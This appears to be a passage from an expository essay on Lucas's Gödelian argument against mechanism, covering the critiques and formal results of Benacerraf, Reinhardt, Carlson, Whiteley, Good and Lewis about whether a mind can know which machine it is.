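But Lucas doesn't have an argument for each number. He says that when the mechanist names a machine, he can check whether it contains arithmetic and whether its output lies within S*, and if both are true, "then I shall know that they are". This does not follow. If M's output lies within S*, then each sentence M prints follows from things Lucas can prove, but proving that this holds for everything M will ever print takes a further step. Similarly, PA proves every instance of G(PA) but cannot prove G(PA) itself.

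To show how hard the check can be, Koellner describes a machine that prints everything that follows from PA together with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. This machine is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Nobody had proved the hypothesis when Koellner wrote in 2018, so nobody could prove that the machine was consistent. Lucas could reply that an idealised mind could settle the question. But Koellner objects that an argument against mechanism cannot start by assuming a mind that can tell whether any given machine is consistent.

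So the mechanist only has to accept, for each machine, that if I can prove (a) and (b) of it, then it cannot prove everything in S*. All these conditionals can be true even if one machine matches me, provided I can't prove both (a) and (b) of that machine.

Suppose that Lucas is such a machine, M, and that an opponent names it. Benacerraf had pointed out that a human mechanist might never think of a machine complicated enough, so beating every machine that people propose would prove little. Lucas replied that he could out-Gödel any machine that Satan named. If Satan names M, Lucas can work out G(M) from the program and prove that G(M) is true if M is consistent. But he cannot prove that M is consistent, because M could then prove it too. To Lucas, M looks like any other long program whose consistency he has not proved. He has already beaten many weaker machines and may expect to beat this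 one too. In his 1951 lecture, Gödel observed that a mind in this position would mistake its inability to understand itself for "boundlessness or inexhaustibility".

Lucas claimed that he can be "absolutely sure" of not knowing that he is any particular machine only if he is not a machine at all. But by Benacerraf's argument, if Lucas is a machine that contains arithmetic and proves only truths, and he can prove that he proves only truths, then he can still be sure that he will never prove which machine he is.

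### The paradox in the appendix

In an appendix, Benacerraf raises a problem for his own argument. His reconstruction relies on the principle that whatever I can prove is true. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences also gives a sentence N that is equivalent to "I cannot prove N". Suppose I can prove N. Then N is true by the principle, so I cannot prove N, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore I cannot prove N. But I have just proved this conclusion, and it is equivalent to N, so I can also prove N, which is a contradiction.

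This contradiction follows from just some arithmetic, the principle that whatever I can prove is true, and the principle that whatever I have proved, I can prove. It doesn't depend on the incompleteness theorems or on the assumption that I am a machine. Benacerraf admitted that it "casts serious doubt" on his results. He hoped that enough of his principles would survive to save the argument, and left the matter for another paper. In a footnote he referred to a similar paradox about knowledge that David Kaplan and Richard Montague had published in 1960.

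Logicians have since found a way to state the argument without the paradox. Gödel's construction of N works if "I can prove" expresses a property of sentences' code numbers. These logicians instead treat "I can prove that" as an operator, a phrase that attaches directly to a sentence, as "it is not the case that" does. The construction of N then no longer works, but one can still state that if I can prove a sentence, it is true.

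### Reinhardt and Carlson

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt used such an operator, K, to study what an idealised knower could know about itself. Koellner describes a system of this kind that adds K and a notion of truth to PA. The knower knows the axioms of PA and every truth of logic, and draws every logical consequence of what it knows. Everything it knows is true, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it does. It also knows that all these principles hold. Real people are far more limited, since most truths of logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. But Koellner is being generous to Lucas, because it should be easier to show that a very powerful mind surpasses every machine.

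Reinhardt distinguished three versions of mechanism. Here Mₑ is the machine with number e, and K stands both for "the knower knows that" and for the set of arithmetical sentences the knower knows.

- **Weak:** ∃e (K = Out(Mₑ)). Some machine prints exactly what the knower knows.
- **Strong:** K ∃e (K = Out(Mₑ)). The knower knows that some machine does this.
- **Super strong:** ∃e K (K = Out(Mₑ)). There is a particular machine that the knower knows to be the one.

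Reinhardt proved that the super strong version contradicts the principles about knowledge, which confirms Benacerraf's conclusion in a setting that avoids the appendix's paradox. He also proved that the weak version is consistent with these principles, so nobody can refute mechanism from them alone. He conjectured that the strong version is consistent with them too, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000, using difficult results about infinite ordinal numbers. An idealised knower can therefore know that it is a machine and that everything it knows is true, without knowing which machine it is. Carlson's result also answers the charge of omega-inconsistency. As Alexander explains, its knower is truthful, and no omega-inconsistent theory is true of the whole numbers.

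Alexander showed that a machine can also have the opposite kind of self-knowledge. He constructed a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it has, but does not know that everything it knows is true. The construction uses Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which allows a program to refer to its own code. For each number n, Alexander wrote down a set of axioms that includes "I know a sentence if and only if machine n prints it". A program can list the consequences of each set, and Kleene's theorem guarantees that for some n, machine n prints exactly the consequences of its own axioms. The axioms are then true of that machine. The machine escapes Benacerraf's contradiction because it does not know that whatever it knows is true, so it cannot take the first step of using that principle to prove its own consistency.

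Lucas could still appeal to a principle that Koellner's system leaves out. Koellner says the system seems to cover every assumption that Lucas and Penrose make explicit, so they would have to state the further principle. Gödel hoped that solving the paradoxes about notions such as truth would one day yield a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner's system does not test this hope, because it avoids those paradoxes by applying "true" only to sentences that do not contain the word. According to Cheng, Koellner has also studied a system without that restriction, and it can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind's arithmetical output differs from that of every machine.

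## Can Lucas do anything that no machine could do?

Putnam and Benacerraf asked what Lucas can know about the machine he may be. Whiteley, Good and Lewis asked instead whether a machine could respond to machines the way he does.

### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel: A Reply to Mr Lucas* (1962), C. H. Whiteley took Lucas's account of Gödel's proof for granted and did not defend mechanism. He objected only to settling the issue by "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". To show that people have a limitation like M's, he constructed a sentence about Lucas, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula".

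Call this sentence W. If Lucas can assert W without contradicting himself, then W is false. If he cannot, W is true. So if Lucas is consistent and asserts only truths, he never asserts W, although everyone else can see that it is true. His relation to W resembles M's relation to G(M). If not asserting G(M) makes M inferior to Lucas, then not asserting W should make Lucas inferior to everyone else.

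In his 1990 retrospect, Lucas lists Whiteley's paper among the criticisms of his argument but does not discuss it, though he makes a remark that would apply to it. He says we can dismiss "This statement is untrue" because we don't know what the statement is until someone has made it, and nobody can make it without knowing what they are calling untrue. Gödel's sentence avoids this objection because it is about numbers, but Whiteley's W is open to it, since W refers to itself with the words "this formula" and its phrase "consistently assert" has no exact definition.

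So it matters that W is not a sentence of arithmetic. The mechanism Lucas attacks is about what a mind can establish in arithmetic, and W is not an example of an arithmetical truth that he cannot establish. To express W in arithmetic by Gödel's method, Whiteley would need a program with the same output as Lucas, and the dispute is about whether such a program exists.

W also limits only Lucas. A twin with exactly the same abilities, who knew that he was not Lucas, could assert W. But if M cannot prove G(M), no copy of M can. Whiteley is right that people, too, can be unable to assert a truth that others can see, but this does not answer the narrower argument that Lucas and M differ if one can produce a sentence of arithmetic that the other cannot.

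### Programming the reply

In *Human and Machine Logic* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine could take over Lucas's role. Let F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on be a series like PA, PA₁, PA₂, in which each system adds the Gödel sentence of the one before it, and let Gₙ be the Gödel sentence of Fₙ. A person can always beat a computer that runs Fₙ by printing Gₙ, but Good called this victory "a hollow one" because constructing Gₙ is routine, and a second computer could do it instead.

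One computer can even cover the whole series. In the first round it prints the first theorem of F₀, in the second the first two theorems of F₀ and of F₁, in the third the first three theorems of F₀, F₁ and F₂, and so on. Every theorem of every system in the series appears sooner or later. The program is finite, although it covers infinitely many systems. Good called it F_ω, after omega (ω), the first number after all the whole numbers.

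Counting past the whole numbers in this way is called transfinite counting. Ordinary counting has one move, which is to go on to the next number. Transfinite counting adds another move: after an endless series, go on to the first position that comes after all of it. For example, if we put the even numbers first and the odd numbers after them,

0, 2, 4, 6, … 1, 3, 5, 7, …

then 1 is in position ω, 3 is in position ω + 1, and the first position after the whole list is ω + ω.

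F_ω is a formal system, so it has its own Gödel sentence. Adding this sentence gives F_ω+1, and the process continues as far as anyone can count. But a program that carries it out needs a name for each position to keep track of which sentences it has added. The even and odd numbers can serve as names for the positions before ω + ω, but later positions need more elaborate schemes.

No program can list a name for every position that some program could describe. Suppose a program lists descriptions of orderings like the one above, each of which allows transfinite counting from beginning to end. Placing all these orderings one after another and adding a single item at the end produces an ordering longer than any on the list. A program can describe this ordering too, so the list was incomplete. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved a theorem of this kind in the 1930s.

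A person who follows a fixed method of naming positions has the same limitation, because a machine could follow that method. Perhaps people can keep inventing new methods when the old ones run out. Good thought it natural to call transfinite counting "creative" for this reason, but he saw no evidence that it could not be formalised, and believed that a well-written program could count as far as any person. To make a case, the mentalist (Good's word for Lucas's side) must describe how he improves on a program, but then someone can program that improvement. Good concluded that mentalists should base their argument on transfinite counting and forget about Gödel's theorem, which he called a red herring in the title of a 1969 sequel.

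In *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder*, Lucas (1968) replied that Good had mistaken the game. He agreed that a game of one-upmanship would end in a draw, because each side can always beat the other's last move. But he had proposed a "matching game", in which the question is whether one specified machine is equal to one particular person. Lucas described himself as "not effortlessly superior, but incontrovertibly unequal". He said that what some other machine can print is irrelevant, a point he also made to Benacerraf.

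This is a good answer to the charge that he was claiming superiority. But Lucas could differ from F₀ and still be the second computer. To show that he is not a machine, he has to be able to answer every machine, and Good argues that a definite method for doing so would itself be a program.

Lucas argued in 1990 that transfinite counting is a problem only for the mechanist, who has to invent names for the later positions, while the mind "needs only to go on to the next one". The next Gödel sentence is easy to write down, but it may be hard to know that it is true. Suppose the mechanist names a machine that adds Gödel sentences along some very long ordering. The usual reason for trusting each added sentence is that everything before it is sound. That reasoning has to start somewhere, and it fails if the ordering contains a series that runs backwards forever, like the negative numbers. No mechanical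 test can determine for every program whether it describes an ordering without such a series. Lucas reports that Turing thought recognising suitable orderings required intuition. So Lucas may have to understand the mechanist's ordering before he can safely assert the next Gödel sentence.

Lucas also quotes Good's demand that he prove "that he personally can always make the improvement". Good thought such a proof impossible, because anyone who had it could use it to design a machine that always made the improvement too. In 1980 the philosopher Judson Webb turned this into a dilemma. Either Lucas's method is definite enough for us to be sure that it works, in which case a machine can follow it, or it cannot show that he is not a machine.

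Lucas answered that both critics assume that an argument is invalid unless someone can formalise it. He compared himself to someone arguing with a finitist, who does not accept proof by mathematical induction. Suppose the finitist grants that 0 has a certain property and that if any number has it, so does the next. If the finitist denies that a particular number has the property, Lucas can refute him. Lucas can also see that every number has it, though the finitist won't accept this general claim. In the same way, Lucas said, he has "got the hang of" refuting machines and can see that he could refute any of them.

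But in the case of induction, the finitist's two concessions guarantee that the refutation works for every number. Lucas has no such guarantee that he can establish the consistency of every consistent machine.

### Lucas arithmetic

David Lewis, in *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969), thought that the critics had missed something "true and important" in the argument. He took Lucas to be defending a rule of inference:

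**R.** If S is the whole output of a machine M, infer Con(M) from S.

Rule R is sound because if every sentence in S is true, then S is consistent, and so Con(M) is true. M may be any machine that prints sentences, even one that does not print everything that follows from them. Lewis defined Lucas arithmetic as everything that follows from the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) by ordinary logic and R. The theorems of PA are the output of a machine, so R yields Con(PA). PA together with Con(PA) is the output of another machine, so R yields a consistency sentence for that machine too. R also applies to the endless series of systems as a whole, much as Good's construction does. Anyone who believes the axioms of PA has just as much reason to believe everything in Lucas arithmetic.

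No machine prints exactly the sentences of Lucas arithmetic:

1. Suppose that a machine A does.
2. By R, Con(A) is in Lucas arithmetic, so A prints Con(A).
3. A contains PA, so by the second incompleteness theorem A is inconsistent.
4. But if the axioms of PA are true, Lucas arithmetic contains only truths, so A is consistent. This is a contradiction.

If Lucas could produce all of Lucas arithmetic, he would therefore not be a machine. But he can produce a theorem of Lucas arithmetic only if he can recognise it as one, and Lewis saw no reason to think he always can. In an ordinary formal system, a patient person can recognise a theorem by checking a proof of it. In Lucas arithmetic, however, some proofs are infinitely long, because R can take infinitely many sentences as premises. Even for finite proofs, no mechanical procedure can always tell whether someone has applied R correctly.

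One example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let B be a machine that prints "0 = 0" and then tests the even numbers from 4 upwards. If it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it prints "0 ≠ 0". If the conjecture is true, B's whole output is "0 = 0", and R allows us to infer Con(B) from that one sentence. Con(B) implies that B never prints "0 ≠ 0", so the conjecture follows. Goldbach's conjecture, if true, therefore has a short proof in Lucas arithmetic. But to check that R applies, we have to know that B will never print anything else, which is equivalent to the conjecture.

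We can replace the search in this example with any other program, and have B print "0 ≠ 0" if that program halts. A mechanical method for checking uses of R would then let us determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved no mechanical method can do. Lewis concluded that Lucas can certainly go beyond PA and still be a machine, as long as there is some theorem of Lucas arithmetic that he cannot recognise.

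In *Mechanism: A Rejoinder*, Lucas (1970) accepted that no mind can produce all of Lucas arithmetic. But he said he needed only "a single theorem" for each machine the mechanist names, as long as he can see that it is true and the machine cannot produce it.

One sentence would be enough to distinguish Lucas from M, but Lewis's objection also applies to that sentence. Suppose that Lucas is M and that everything M prints is in Lucas arithmetic. By R, Con(M) is in Lucas arithmetic too. To recognise this, Lucas would have to know that all of M's output is in Lucas arithmetic. If M is consistent, it never prints Con(M), and so Lucas never produces it. He might recognise many other theorems and still be unable to recognise the one that would distinguish him from M.

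Lucas was unhappy with calling R a rule because he thought rules should be definite and finite. He saw R as a pattern of inference that a mind would accept, and he thought that accepting such patterns without a rulebook distinguished minds from machines. But the difficulty in the Goldbach example is finding out whether R applies to B, and even someone who accepts R completely still has to do that.

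In *Gödel's Theorem and Mechanism*, David Coder (1969) objected that some people can do arithmetic but cannot follow Gödel's proof, so Lucas had shown at most that some minds are not machines. Lucas answered that one mind that is not a machine is enough to refute mechanism, and that people who cannot follow the proof still share the ability to think up new arguments.

### Before and after the accusation

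Lewis returned to the argument ten years later in *Lucas against Mechanism II* (1979). He had thought that the mechanist in Lucas's game only made the argument easier to present, but Lucas insisted that the argument depends on the mechanist making the first move. Lewis accepted this and argued that if Lucas produces G(M) because someone has accused him of being M, then the accusation changes his output, so we have to distinguish between his output before and after it.

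Let Out(Lucas) be the arithmetic Lucas is prepared to produce when nobody has accused him of being a particular machine, and let Out⁺(Lucas) be what he is prepared to produce when accused of being a particular machine M. A machine can respond to accusations too, so let Out(M) be M's ordinary output and Out⁺(M) its output when accused of being M.

Lewis granted that Out(Lucas) contains only truths, since it is just the arithmetic everybody accepts, and that it includes the axioms of PA. He also granted that Out⁺(Lucas) consists of Out(Lucas) plus a single sentence, E, which says M's output is consistent.

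Suppose the accusation is true, so that Lucas is M. Then Out(M) = Out(Lucas) and Out⁺(M) = Out⁺(Lucas). The consequences of Out⁺(M) form a formal system that contains PA and proves E. If E expresses the consistency of this system, then by the second theorem the system is inconsistent. But Lucas reasons that E must be true, because his output is true and he is supposing that M's output is his own. If E is true, the system contains only truths and is consistent, so the accusation seems to lead to a contradiction.

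Lewis objected that "M's output" is ambiguous. If E is the claim that Out(M) is consistent, then Lucas's reasoning is correct, and E is true if Lucas is M. But the system that proves E is larger than Out(M), because it also contains E. There is no contradiction, because a consistent system can prove that a smaller system is consistent, as PA₁ proves the consistency of PA.

If E says instead that Out⁺(M) is consistent, the second theorem applies. The system proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and E is false. But Lucas no longer has a good reason to believe E. He cannot infer E from the claim that everything in Out⁺(M) is true, because Out⁺(M) includes E itself and the argument would be circular.

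Machines can behave in both ways. A machine whose ordinary output is the theorems of PA can be programmed to add Con(PA), a new truth, when someone correctly tells it which machine it is. Another machine might respond with a sentence E that means PA together with E is consistent. We can construct such a sentence by Gödel's method, but it is false, because PA together with E proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Lewis wrote that, for all we know, Lucas may be a machine of either kind, or not a machine.

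In 1984 Lucas replied that he can in principle calculate a Gödel sentence for any machine. If someone accuses him of being a particular machine M, he can see that M's Gödel sentence is true if the accusation is, because he can do Peano arithmetic and M is supposed to be an adequate description of him. This reply still leaves it ambiguous whether the Gödel sentence is about M's ordinary output or its output after the accusation. If it is about the ordinary output, Lucas can derive it from the supposition that he is M, but M may also produce it after the accusation. If it is about the output after the accusation, Lucas can infer from the supposition only that this output is the same as his own, including the sentence he is about to add. He has reason to trust the whole output only if he already has reason to trust that sentence.

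A machine could also copy Lucas's policy for every accusation, not only for true ones. Given the program of any machine N, a machine can routinely write down a sentence expressing that N's output is consistent. So if some machine can produce Out(Lucas), another can produce the same arithmetic and also answer every accusation exactly as Lucas does. Lucas could avoid this by answering only after checking that N is consistent. No machine can make that check correctly in every case, but Lucas would have to show that he can.
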